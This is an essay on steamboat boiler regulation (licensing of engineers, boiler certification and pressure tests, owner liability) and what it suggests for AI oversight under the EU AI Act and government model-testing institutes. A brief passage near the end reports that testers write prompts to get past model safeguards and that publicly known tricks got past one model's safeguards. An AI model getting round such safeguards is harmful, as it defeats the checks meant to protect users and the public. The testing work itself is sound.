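# Should AI oversight license people or certify systems? The record of steamboat regulation

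## Steamboats, boilers and the ways to regulate a dangerous machine

On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded on the Ohio River at Cincinnati. Ten weeks later Congress passed the first federal safety law for steamboats. It passed two more in 1852 and 1871. Together, these laws used the main tools a government has for controlling a dangerous technology: licensing the people who work with it, certifying the machines, and holding owners responsible for harm. Governments face much the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI). The steamboat laws are useful evidence because one country tried all these tools on one kind of machine and kept records of what happened.

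The *Moselle* was less than four weeks old when she exploded. According to Ohio Memory's *The Steamboat Moselle Disaster*, her builders finished her on March 31 at the Fulton shipyards, just east of Cincinnati, and she was already famous for her speed. Four days before the explosion, The Cincinnati Chronicle's *Steam Boat Moselle* called her 72-hour run from St. Louis the fastest its writers had noticed on the western waters, and described her captain as a gentleman "well calculated to give satisfaction".

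On the afternoon of the 25th, the *Moselle* left the Cincinnati wharf for Louisville and St. Louis, but first went about a mile upriver to Fulton to pick up more passengers. Isaac Perrin, the captain and owner, kept the boilers at full steam during the stop. According to Ohio Memory, he wanted to race past the onlookers on shore and overtake a boat that had left just ahead of him. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) repeats a story from an 1856 steamboat directory that one passenger got off in protest at the lack of care. The boilers burst when the *Moselle* was some thirty feet from the bank, and Perrin died in the blast.

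Nobody knows exactly how many others died. White gives 81 dead, Ohio Memory gives a range of 85 to 150, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives 151. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors, which would mean over 180 deaths. Much of the spread comes from the missing. Relief committees in Cincinnati listed 81 killed and another 55 missing, and many passengers had boarded minutes before the explosion without anyone taking their names. The figure of 81 therefore seems to count only the known dead. OhioPix's *Explosion of the Moselle* also reports 117 survivors, but out of about 266 aboard, which would mean about 149 deaths. A toll near 150 is probably the best estimate.

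The *Moselle* was an extreme case of a common accident. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) cites a count of 2,221 people killed by boiler explosions on American steamboats in roughly the three decades to 1848, about four-fifths of them on the western rivers (the Ohio, the Mississippi and their tributaries). Traffic was growing fast over the same years, from 31 million passenger-miles in 1825 to 385 million in 1838, by Langlois and colleagues' estimate.

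### How a western boiler worked

Boats on the calm, deep rivers of the East could use heavy engines running on steam at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch. The western rivers were shallow and swift, so builders there raised the pressure to make engines light and powerful. Western boats ran at 50 to 125 pounds at first and at more than 200 by the mid-1850s, according to Bernhardt.

The boiler was an iron cylinder lying on its side. Langlois and colleagues describe a typical one as 32 feet long and 42 inches across, made of wrought iron a quarter of an inch thick, and a boat might carry seven of them in a row. The fire burned in a firebox at one end. Hot gas travelled under the cylinder to the far end, heating the water from below, then came back through two large pipes, called flues, that ran through the water and heated it from within. The gas then went up the chimneys. Steam collected above the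 water, and a pipe carried it to the engine, where it drove the piston that turned the paddle wheels.

The flues had to stay under water because the water carried heat away from the iron. A bare flue with burning gas inside it could turn red hot, soften, and cave in under the pressure of the steam around it, spraying scalding water and steam over anyone nearby. According to Bernhardt, a western steamboat usually had only one inch of water over the flues, compared with six or seven inches in a low-pressure boiler and about fourteen in a locomotive. To check the level, the engineer opened small taps set at different heights and watched whether water or steam came out.

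A feed pump forced fresh water into the boiler against the steam pressure. On the boats of the 1830s the main engine drove this pump, so when the boat stopped, the pump stopped too, while the fire kept making steam. The water level then fell if the steam escaped, and the pressure rose if the crew held it in. A separately powered pump, known on the rivers as the "doctor", eventually remedied this because it could feed the boilers at a landing, but it came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

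The last protection was the safety valve, a plug that a weighted lever held down over an opening in the boiler. When the steam exceeded a set pressure, it lifted the plug and escaped until the pressure dropped. Adding weight to the lever allowed more pressure to build, and crews had reason to want this because a boat that lost power in a strong current could hit the rocks or another boat. Bernhardt writes that ordinary engineers habitually disabled the valve. He also repeats an 1830 report of a captain who jumped on the valve during a race and swore that he would win or blow up.

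A little arithmetic shows what the extra pressure did. Steam stretches a boiler around its circumference, and for a thin cylinder the stress in the iron is

stress = steam pressure × radius ÷ plate thickness.

In a boiler shell with a radius of 21 inches and quarter-inch plate, the stress on the iron is 84 times the steam pressure. Steam at 100 pounds per square inch puts 8,400 pounds on each square inch of iron, and steam at 200 puts 16,800. Rivet holes, wear and bad metal leave less sound iron to carry that load. When a shell gave way, much of the hot water inside flashed into steam at once. Bernhardt compares the energy in one cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 pounds of pressure with that in a pound of gunpowder. People disputed for decades why particular boilers burst and whether to blame the iron or the crew.

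### Who did what

The owner paid for the boat and its equipment and hired its officers. Ownership was often shared, and in 1840 nearly a third of western boats had five or more owners, including merchants and boatbuilders. The master, or captain, decided when the boat left, where it stopped and how hard it ran. He was frequently a part owner, and Langlois and colleagues note that he often had less experience with steamboats than the men under him.

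The pilot steered. Rivermen had been learning that trade on keelboats and barges long before steam, and pilots had a good reputation.

A steamboat's engineer ran its engine and boilers rather than designing them. He watched the water, worked the pumps and had charge of the safety valve. The river trade grew faster than the supply of people who understood steam, and some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. In an 1830 letter quoted by Bernhardt, T. J. Haldeman, himself an engineer and captain, complained that "scarcely one engineer in twenty" could do the calculation for a safety valve.

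The boilermaker and the inspector also mattered, though neither sailed with the boat. The boilermaker cut and riveted the plates, which determined the thickness and quality of the iron. A captain could not easily judge these afterwards, and some of the iron carried fraudulent quality stamps. The inspector examined the hull or the boilers for the government and signed a statement of his findings. In April 1838 there were no federal inspectors. A few states, including Kentucky and Indiana, had passed inspection laws, but Invention & Technology calls these virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within each state.

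### License, certificate and liability

A license is official permission for a named person or company to do a kind of work. Officials can refuse, suspend or revoke it. (Congress also used the word for the papers a boat needed to trade.) A certificate is an official finding that a particular machine or system met set requirements on a given date. Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm after it has happened, usually by paying for it, though a legislature can add criminal penalties.

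Suppose all three had been in force when the *Moselle* stopped at Fulton. Under licensing, someone would have examined her engineer before he took charge of four high-pressure boilers, and the risk of losing his license would have given him a reason to refuse Perrin's orders. But Perrin chose to hold the steam, and a law that licensed only engineers and pilots would not have applied to him. According to a letter printed in Scientific American's *The Recent Steamboat Explosions*, inspectors revoked the engineer's license after the 1858 disaster on the steamboat *Ocean Spray* but had no power over the captain and mate, who held no licenses.

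To issue a certificate, an inspector would have examined boilers that had been in service for less than a month. He might have found thin plate or poor iron, but he might just as easily have approved them. The certificate could also have set a working pressure, the highest at which the boilers were allowed to run. That would have given the engineer a limit to hold Captain Perrin to, provided that somebody aboard could measure the steam pressure and was willing to argue with the captain.

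Perrin would have been liable as the owner, and because he was dead, liability would have passed to his estate and any partners. The threat of ruinous damages might have made him more careful beforehand, but he was already risking his own life by being aboard, so it may have added little.

The day after the explosion the mayor of Cincinnati held a public meeting that called on Congress to act. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill that January and the House had refused to move. Now it did, and the main steps over the next 33 years were these:

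- **July 1838.** U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required inspection certificates for hulls and boilers and told owners to employ skilled engineers. It also made a boiler explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.
- **August 1852.** The U.S. Congress set detailed standards for boilers, including a yearly hydrostatic test, in which inspectors filled a cold boiler with water and raised the pressure above the working level to see whether it held. It also brought in licenses for engineers and pilots, which the U.S. Congress put into effect at once, leaving most of the other rules until early 1853.
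- **February 1871.** U.S. Congress' *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* reorganized the inspection service. Licensing now reached captains and chief mates as well, and their licenses have their own sections in the later codification, *Title 52 Steam Vessels*.

### The AI side, and a provisional match

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are very long lists of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. In basic training, software has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text, then adjusts every weight slightly to make the right continuation more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training favors answers that people or other software rate as good. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run an exact copy of the model.

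The developer is the organization that trains the model. Its staff choose the data and methods but do not write out the model's behavior rule by rule, so even they have to test the model to learn what it will do. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. One evaluation might ask the model a thousand medical questions, while another might place it in a simulated office and record whether it deletes files without permission.

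The deployer is the organization that puts an AI system to use. For example, a hospital might buy access to a model and have it draft letters to patients. The hospital's staff write the standing instructions, decide which records the system can open, and may or may not check the letters. The user is whoever gives the system a particular task, here perhaps a nurse. One company can fill several roles, as Perrin did. OpenAI, for instance, trains its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT.

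Some steamboat roles seem to have counterparts in AI. The matches below are provisional, and how well they fit still has to be tested, because a finding about steamboat engineers applies to AI only if somebody in AI does an engineer's job.

| On the river | Possible AI counterpart | Where the match may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Boilermaker | Developer | A developer often runs the model itself and can alter it after the sale |
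| Boiler | Model | A boiler sat in one boat; identical copies of a model can run in thousands of places |
| Owner | Deployer | Developer and deployer may be the same company |
| Master | Manager who decides how the deployer uses the system | The manager may be nowhere near the system when it fails |
| Engineer | Deployer's staff who set up and watch the system | Software may do part of this work |
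| Pilot | User | Pilots had a trade; most users have no special training |
| Inspector | Government examiner or outside tester | A tester may need the developer's help to get access |
| Hydrostatic test | Evaluation | Pressure has an agreed unit; a tendency to mislead people does not |
| Passenger | Anyone the system affects | People may not know that an AI system is involved |

The row for the engineer matters most for the choice between licensing and certifying. A steamboat engineer stood next to the boiler, within reach of the valve, and everyone aboard knew who he was. In the hospital, the nearest equivalent might be the technician who wrote the instructions months ago or the nurse who skims each letter before it goes out, or there might be no equivalent.

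## The case for licensing people

In 1848 Congress asked Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, whether changing patent law would help to stop boilers exploding. He replied on December 30 in the U.S. Patent Office's *Report of the commissioner of patents*. Inventors had by then patented more than four hundred safety devices for boilers. According to Mashaw (2008) in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, a history of American administrative law before the Civil War, Burke surveyed the available alarms and pressure-relief mechanisms and found that none was fail-safe. He concluded that "the imperfection of the engine or its appendages" was not the source of the danger.

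Burke thought responsibility for explosions lay largely with the engineer. The 1838 law already required owners to employ skilled engineers, but Mashaw reports that this was completely ineffective. That is not very surprising, since nobody checked an engineer's skill until something had exploded. He thought the most useful single step would be to require engineers to complete a training course and pass a strict government examination for a license. The Army and Navy already certified their doctors this way, and Burke remarked that an incompetent engineer killed far more people at once than an incompetent physician did.

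Burke's argument goes beyond a complaint about bad engineers, because nearly every safeguard on an 1840s boiler depended on the man in charge of it. The gauge taps showed the water level only if the engineer opened them and understood what came out, and the safety valve protected the boat only if he left the weights alone. Better equipment might therefore add little in the hands of a three-month apprentice. A good engineer could also deal with trouble that no designer or inspector had foreseen, such as a pump failing in a storm. Burke also wanted tougher liability for owners. He had little enthusiasm for more detailed federal rules, but if Congress was going to regulate anything in advance, he wanted it to be the engineer.

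### Why engineers and owners both asked for it

The engineers of Cincinnati had reached a similar conclusion earlier. In the early 1840s, in a document that Bernhardt quotes, they complained that the government let men run engines who knew no more than "any schoolboy may be taught in a few lessons". These men worked for so little that they were driving good engineers out. The engineers wanted an examining board of qualified practical engineers in every port of entry. They pressed their case again in *Relative to steamboat explosions*, a 21-page supplement to their petition to Congress, dated January 18, 1844.

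On the same day, Representative Tibbatts introduced a bill in the House that would have set up boards of this kind. U.S. Congress' *A Bill To amend an act* would have required a chief engineer on a high-pressure boat to have six years' experience, or two if he had served an apprenticeship building steamboat engines and could put one together himself. A second engineer would have needed three years, or six months with the same apprenticeship. Five practical chief engineers in each port would have examined the candidates. A judge would have appointed the first board on the recommendation of the local engineers' association, and the qualified engineers would have elected later boards every year. The bill also set aside $20,000 for two engineering schools, in Cincinnati and St. Louis. Representative Bowlin reintroduced it in February 1848, and the House shelved it within three weeks.

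Skilled engineers wanted licensing, which would have given them less competition and better pay and let their own colleagues decide who entered the trade. Licensing would limit whom steamboat owners could hire, yet Langlois and colleagues report that owners and other businessmen pushed for the licensing provision of 1852. Business firms were also among those who signed a St. Louis petition, *Memorial on Steam-boat Accidents*, which asked Congress for laws on the qualifications of engineers and pilots and on the responsibilities of owners.

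Langlois and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. One is that owners hoped to shift some of the cost of training and selecting engineers onto the government and the engineers themselves. The other is that licensing got owners out of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

For example, suppose two steamboat owners compete on a river, and hiring an unqualified engineer saves an owner $60 a month. Each unqualified engineer also frightens travelers away from steamboats in general, which costs each owner $40 a month. An owner who switches to an unqualified engineer comes out $20 ahead, whatever his rival does. But if both switch, each saves $60 and loses $80, so both are $20 worse off than if neither had switched. A law that bars unqualified engineers prevents this loss by stopping both owners from switching.

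If passengers could tell which boat had the good engineer, they would avoid the other one, and its owner would bear the whole cost of hiring a worse engineer. Most passengers probably could not tell, so owners had good reason to save on wages. W. W. Guthrie, an engineer whom Bernhardt quotes, saw young men replace the engineers who had taught them simply because they were "going for less wages".

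### What Congress enacted

The law Congress passed on August 30, 1852 made it illegal to work as an engineer or pilot on a U.S. passenger steamer without a license, or to employ anyone who lacked one, with a $100 penalty for each offense. The two local inspectors assigned an engineer to a class and licensed him for one year if they were satisfied that his "character, habits of life, knowledge, and experience" made him safe to trust with the job. A pilot had to show skill and trustworthiness, and his license covered only certain waters. The inspectors examined him on the waterway where he meant to work, according to *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein, 1992).

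This was less than Burke had asked for. Mashaw points out that Congress prescribed neither a course of study nor a strict examination, and left the inspectors to judge. They seem to have asked hard questions. Those on a list that Bernhardt dates to around 1853 required the candidate to calculate the strength of a 42-inch boiler with two 16-inch flues, say what he would do first if he found the water low, and describe his drinking habits. Good answers may not have made a good engineer, and the inspectors worked quickly. Those at Louisville licensed 263 engineers and assistants and 176 pilots in their first three months.

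Congress also tried to stop rejected men from applying elsewhere. Inspectors could not license a man whom another district had rejected as unfit, and customs officers circulated the names of people who had received, lost or failed to get a license. An applicant who thought the local inspectors had wronged him could appeal to the supervising inspector within thirty days.

The license came with a duty to report. Engineers and pilots had to help the inspectors examine their boat and point out every defect in the hull or steam machinery. They also had to report, at the earliest opportunity, any accident that did serious damage and might endanger life. If they failed to do so, the inspectors had to revoke their licenses. The inspectors were required to test a boat's boilers only once a year, whereas its engineer saw them every working day, so the clause gave the government information that it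 could hardly have afforded to pay its own staff to collect. Mates had the same duty to report but held no license that could be revoked.

In 1871 Congress closed that gap by licensing captains and chief mates too. Inspectors had to look into a captain's capacity, experience, habits and character, and to suspend or revoke his license for drunkenness, neglect or a willful violation of the law. They examined a chief mate on stowing cargo and handling the boat. Every licensed officer now had to report defects or face the same penalty. The 1871 law also covered many boats that the 1852 law had left out.

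| Role | 1852 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer and pilot | License, on passenger steamers | License, also on tugs, ferries and freight boats |
| Captain | No license | License |
| Chief mate | No license, but a duty to report defects | License |
| Boilermaker | No license; $500 penalty for using unstamped iron | No license; $1,000 fine for several kinds of bad work |

Neither law licensed boilermakers. In 1852 Congress regulated them through rules about the product. The manufacturer had to stamp boiler plate with his name and the quality of the iron, and anyone who built a steamboat boiler from unstamped plate owed $500. In 1871 Congress added a fine for knowingly using bad iron or delivering a boiler with known faults. The fine also applied to a boilermaker who "drifted" a rivet hole, which meant forcing a tapered pin through holes that did not line up. But he needed no examination to open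 a shop, and no inspector could close it by revoking a license. The steamboat record therefore provides evidence about licensing the people who operate a dangerous machine, but very little about licensing the people who build one.

### How a license might prevent an explosion

The simplest way licensing can make steamboats safer is screening, which changes who gets the job. This works only if examiners can tell good candidates from bad ones, but they needn't be very good at it. If the worst engineers cause a large share of the explosions, an exam that only weeds out men who cannot read a gauge or stay sober could save many lives.

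The threat of losing the license influences engineers who have already passed the exam. An engineer with no savings had little to fear from a lawsuit, but inspectors could end his career as an engineer by revoking his license after a hearing, without persuading a jury. The strength of the threat is roughly the chance of getting caught multiplied by what he would lose, which is the gap between an engineer's pay and the pay in his next best job. So the threat is weak where licensed work pays badly. It can also backfire, because an engineer who has damaged a boiler through neglect may have a better chance of keeping his license if he hides the damage than if he reports it.

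A license can also carry a duty that overrides the employer's orders. Under the 1852 law, anyone who overloaded a safety valve or ran a boiler above its certified pressure committed a crime, "whether acting under orders or not". The penalty was $200 and up to eighteen months in prison. This applied to everybody aboard, but the engineer could also lose his license, and with it his trade. The law did not protect engineers from dismissal, so a captain could still fire one who refused an order, but any lawful replacement would have had the same duty and the same license to lose. Without licensing, the captain could have looked for anyone willing to follow the order. But the engineer's best ground for refusing was the pressure written on the boat's certificate, so this part of the case for licensing people depends on certifying machines.

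The engineer's power to stop the boat was weaker. On river steamers, if the engineer on watch thought that damaged machinery made it unsafe to go on, the boat had to anchor or tie up as soon as it prudently could. But the Act let the captain continue anyway. If he did, he and the owners were liable for any resulting injury to passengers, however careful they had been. The 1844 bill would have gone further and fined any officer who refused to stop. Bernhardt reports that captains and owners found the engineers' power quite controversial, but overstates it in describing the Act as empowering engineers to overrule their captains. The inspectors evidently expected engineers to think about such conflicts, since one examination question was "how far should the officers of the boat control your actions?"

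### Licenses and competence duties in AI

Some of the best-known licensing proposals in AI concern companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license work on AI models above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework that September. Regulators could use such licenses to screen developers and threaten them with the loss of their business. But a company's license would not by itself give anyone inside the company a reason to refuse an order, because the company both holds the license and gives the orders.

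In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma argues that engineers should need a license to build commercial AI products, and that they should develop technical standards and police their own profession, much as doctors do. This could give an engineer at a developer grounds to refuse to release a model she thought unsafe. But these engineers are the counterparts of steamboat boilermakers, whom Congress never licensed. The steamboat record is more relevant to the developer's staff who run a model after its release, watch for trouble and can shut it off, and to people who do similar work for a deployer.

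The European Union's AI Act regulates the competence of such people without licensing them. As adopted in 2024, its Article 4 requires companies that provide or deploy AI systems to take measures so that their staff understand AI well enough for their work. Article 14 requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first, to design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the Article 4 duty on companies with a duty on governments to encourage staff training in AI, and postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

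These duties look more like the American law of 1838 than the law of 1852. The employer has to find a competent person, and no official examines her. The duties have more force than the 1838 law, because regulators can fine a deployer for breaching Article 26 without waiting for an accident. But the nurse who oversees the hospital's system has no license to lose if she ignores a fault. She also has no personal duty to report the fault to the regulator, since Article 26 places that duty on the hospital.

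A license modeled on the 1852 steamboat law would require her to pass an examination before she took the job and to report serious faults to an inspector from outside the hospital. If she switched the system off, her manager could turn it back on only by accepting liability for whatever happened next.

### The cost of keeping people out

Licensing raises costs and excludes newcomers. The 1844 bill was an extreme case, since it would have let established engineers elect the board that decided who could compete with them. Its requirement of six years' experience would be absurd in AI today, because it would exclude everyone who entered the field after 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The expense of licensing would also be harder for small companies to bear than for large ones. Licensing could also lead to deaths. Langlois and colleagues note that there is reason to think stagecoaches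 were considerably more dangerous than steamboats, so a rule that raised steamboat fares enough to send travelers back to the road might have killed some of them. Similarly, a hospital that cannot find a licensed overseer might stop using a system that was helping its patients.

But much of this depends on how a government designs the license. In 1852 Congress gave the examinations to salaried public officials rather than to a board elected by engineers, and it required no minimum number of years in the trade. An engineer or pilot paid $5 for his first license and $1 for each renewal. In 1871 Congress raised the fee to $10 for the top grades, but it also ordered inspectors to revoke the license of any engineer or pilot who refused to admit a learner sent by the owner, presumably because some had been refusing. Newcomers had in any case been able to charge less partly because they had not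 learned the trade, and passengers had borne the risk. Still, no design removes the cost altogether, because the threat of revocation works only if licensed people earn more than they could elsewhere, and somebody has to pay the difference.

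## The case for certifying systems

An engineer who kept the water high and left the safety valve alone could still die in an explosion if the boilermaker had used brittle iron or botched a seam. In the early 1830s a steamboat exploded in circumstances that nobody could blame on careless handling. Benjamin Silliman, a Yale professor and founder of a leading scientific journal, concluded that explosions came about "by the energy of the power and by the weakness of the materials". Mashaw describes the accident as a severe blow to the theory that negligence was the problem.

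If a machine can fail no matter who runs it, the government has a reason to examine the machine. An inspector can find thin boiler plate while the boat is docked and nobody is in danger, whereas a court hears about it after people have died. The inspector can also hold every owner to the same standard, so nobody gains by saving money on boilers, as owners did on engineers' wages.

The Senate Commerce Committee took this view in 1840, when it asked for a "compulsory, rigid, scrutinizing inspection" by competent officers under oath. It thought inspections under the 1838 law were too often a formality. Langlois and colleagues call even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test. According to Mashaw, the committee also recommended many of the technical requirements that Congress enacted twelve years later.

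### What the inspectors had to check

The 1852 rules started with the iron used to make boilers. The U.S. Congress set a fine of up to $500 and up to two years in prison for anyone who forged the stamps on boiler plate. Inspectors also had to judge the iron themselves and reject any boiler whose plate was not as good as iron made with charcoal, which was usually less brittle than iron made with coal. The stamps were hard to police. Mashaw reports that the Board of Supervising Inspectors, the nine federal officials who oversaw the local inspectors and made rules for them, frequently complained about fraud.

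Congress also guarded against low water by requiring high-pressure boilers to have at least four inches of water over the flues, instead of the usual one, and a supply that could maintain that level "whether such vessel is in motion or not". In practice that meant a separately powered pump, such as the doctor pump. An engineer who let the level fall below three inches without an unavoidable cause owed a $100 penalty, and if the boiler then exploded he could go to prison for six to eighteen months.

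Every boat needed gauges for water level and steam pressure, so the engineer no longer had to guess at either. The flues of high-pressure boilers also needed pieces of soft metal alloy that would melt and let steam escape if the boiler got too hot. Steam gets hotter as its pressure rises, so a maker could choose an alloy that would melt at about the highest permitted pressure.

The Act required inspectors to see that safety valves were "sufficient in number", and let them put one wholly beyond the crew's control if they thought safety required it. A locked valve was a clever safeguard because it worked even if the engineer was drunk or the captain was racing, but Congress left inspectors to decide which boats needed one. Later accounts often overstate the rule by describing two valves, one of them locked away from the crew, as compulsory. Mashaw does this, as do Langlois and colleagues and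 the Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is The Latest In A Series Of Marine Regulatory Systems*.

When the two local inspectors approved a boat, they filled in a certificate recording the size and material of each boiler, the test pressure, the permitted working pressure, the load on each safety valve, and the pumps, lifeboats and fire equipment. They swore before an official that, in their "deliberate conviction", the boat could run without danger to life from any fault in its construction or condition. An inspector who knowingly certified something false risked a $500 fine, six months in prison, or both. If the inspectors refused a certificate, they had to give their reasons in writing, and the owner could not try another board until he had fixed the faults they had found.

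A passenger steamer could not get the papers it needed to trade without the certificate. The owner also had to post a copy where passengers would see it, so a traveler who could not judge a boiler could at least check that somebody else had. Between annual inspections, inspectors had to look over arriving and departing boats often enough to catch new defects, and they could order repairs.

### The yearly pressure test

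The most important part of the boiler inspection was the hydrostatic test, in which the boiler was filled with cold water under pressure. Cold water was much safer than steam because it hardly compresses and so stores little energy. A boiler that fails under cold water will usually split or leak, where one full of steam would explode. Congress told the Treasury to supply instruments of uniform construction, so that a test in New Orleans would give the same result as one in Pittsburgh. The Board chose the type of pump, and the Navy agreed to make the pumps at its Washington yard.

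The Act set different ratios of test pressure to working pressure for high-pressure and low-pressure boilers. High-pressure boilers had to be tested at one and a half times their working pressure, a ratio the Act gave as 165 to 110. Low-pressure boilers could work at three-quarters of their test pressure, so the test was only one and a third times the working pressure. A low-pressure boiler that passed at 40 pounds per square inch could therefore run at 30, while the high-pressure rule would have allowed it less than 27. Historians give different figures. Langlois and colleagues and the Waterways Journal give one and a half times, while Mashaw gives that figure in one passage and the three-quarters rule in another.

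Congress based its standard on a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron plate, and allowed it a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch. The stress around the circumference of such a boiler, called hoop stress, is 84 times the pressure inside. That is 9,240 pounds per square inch at the working pressure and 13,860 at the test pressure of 165.

The Act contains no figure for the strength of iron, but good wrought-iron boiler plate of the period broke at very roughly 50,000 pounds per square inch. The seams were weaker because boilermakers punched rivet holes in the plate. The British engineer William Fairbairn found that a seam with a single row of rivets kept about 56 percent of the plate's strength, which would be about 28,000 pounds per square inch here.

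| Steam or water pressure (pounds per square inch) | Hoop stress (pounds per square inch) | Share of plate strength | Share of seam strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, the working limit | 9,240 | 18% | 33% |
| 165, the test | 13,860 | 28% | 50% |
| 200, above the legal limit | 16,800 | 34% | 60% |

So a sound new boiler should have passed easily, and the test was there to catch unsound ones. On these figures, a seam that had lost just over half its strength to rust, cracks or bad workmanship would fail at 165 pounds, but it would have to lose about two-thirds to fail at 110. That difference was the allowance for a year of further wear before the next inspection. It is doubtful that this was enough, because a cold test could miss faults that heat brought out.

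The allowance also depended on the crew keeping to the limit. By the mid-1850s, western boats were using pressures of 200 pounds and more, which would have put more stress on the iron of a standard-size boiler than the inspectors' test had.

Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with the standard. A 48-inch boiler of the same plate is under more stress at any given pressure, so its working limit would be 110 × 42 ÷ 48, or about 96 pounds. If an old 42-inch boiler had worn down to three-sixteenths of an inch, its limit would fall to about 82 pounds. An owner could therefore keep using a weaker boiler, but only at a lower pressure. An advantage of certifying machines is that the inspector can attach conditions to his approval instead of having to choose between passing a boiler and scrapping it.

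### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The closest equivalent to the steamboat certificate in AI law is the conformity assessment in the EU's AI Act, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells it or puts it to use. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk because of how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

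The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must first check whether the intended use is on the high-risk list. If it is, the developer must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. It must also write technical documentation showing how it has done this. The system is then assessed, and the European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules on who does this. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service last updated in October 2026.

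| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people at a distance | The developer, if it has fully applied official technical standards; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as surgical robots | Whoever the law on that product requires | August 2, 2028 |

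For most of the listed uses, then, the developer assesses itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the procedure in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The developer verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and examines its documentation to see whether the product does. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration and puts the EU's CE safety mark on the system. This is much like letting a steamboat's boilermaker sign its certificate, though regulators can demand the documents later and fine a developer that has broken the rules. No independent person has to look at the system before people start using it.

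Where the Act does require an outside assessor, the developer goes to a notified body, an organization that a national government has approved for the work. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the quality system. It can also run its own tests if it finds the developer's tests unsatisfactory. For most biometric systems, the developer can choose which notified body to use, much as a boat owner could choose his inspector under the 1838 law.

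A high-risk system needs a new assessment if anyone substantially modifies it. Changes that come from the system learning in use are an exception, provided that the developer planned them in advance and described them in the original documentation. This is a sensible way to treat software that changes every few weeks, but it depends on the developer being able to predict how the system will change.

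The table's dates are later than the original ones because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had proposed dropping companies' duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amendment kept it. The amendment also settled which procedure applies when a system falls into two categories. For example, software that ranks emergency patients is on the list of high-risk uses, but if it also counts as a medical device, the developer follows the procedure for medical devices.

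Another amendment gave a larger role to a public body, the Commission's AI Office. The office is now responsible for the outside assessment, and any tests before sale, when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the Act requires such an assessment. The Commission must have notified bodies do the work, and the developer pays. The change will probably affect few systems, most of them biometric, because the office's role does not extend to models built into products such as medical devices.

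### Government testing of new models

A conformity assessment covers a particular system for a particular use. It does not cover the general-purpose model underneath, which might help one person write a cover letter and another attack a computer network. Several governments have set up institutes to test the most capable of these models, often called frontier models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The United States created a counterpart within its national standards agency and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

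In a typical test, the developer gives the institute access to a model before release. The testers ask it questions whose answers would help someone make a biological weapon, for example, and have specialists judge its responses. They may put the model on a simulated computer network to see whether it can break into other machines. They also write prompts meant to get past its safeguards, the training and filters that are supposed to make it refuse dangerous requests.

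The British and American institutes did all of this together in 2024 with a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the American institute's tests, publicly known tricks usually got past the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic had given access under a voluntary agreement, and neither institute could have stopped the release. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make federal testing compulsory.

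The institutes therefore examine models much as the inspectors examined steamboats, but they don't issue certificates. They set no limit equivalent to a boiler's working pressure, and a developer that dislikes a finding can release the model anyway. The findings may still be useful, because a developer can fix a weakness before the public finds it. But voluntary testing lacks one of the main attractions of certification, which is that careless owners have to meet the same standard as careful ones.

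In one respect, AI suits certification better than steam did. Two boilers from the same shop could differ, so inspectors had to test every one. Copies of a model are identical, so one set of tests can cover thousands of them as long as nobody alters the weights or removes the safeguards. A government can also examine a few dozen frontier models far more easily than the millions of people who use them. The drawback is that any fault the testers miss will be in every copy.

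### Approval before release

Some people want to go further and require companies to get government permission before releasing a powerful model. Their usual example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell new drugs in the United States. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed such an agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, testifying beside Sam Altman in the Senate, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy AI widely.

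With drugs, the company has to produce the evidence. It usually tests the drug first on a small group of volunteers to look for dangerous effects, then on patients with the disease, and then on a larger group of patients, whom it compares with others receiving a different treatment or a placebo. The FDA reviews the results and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. If it approves the drug, it also approves the label, and it can demand further studies or withdraw its approval later.

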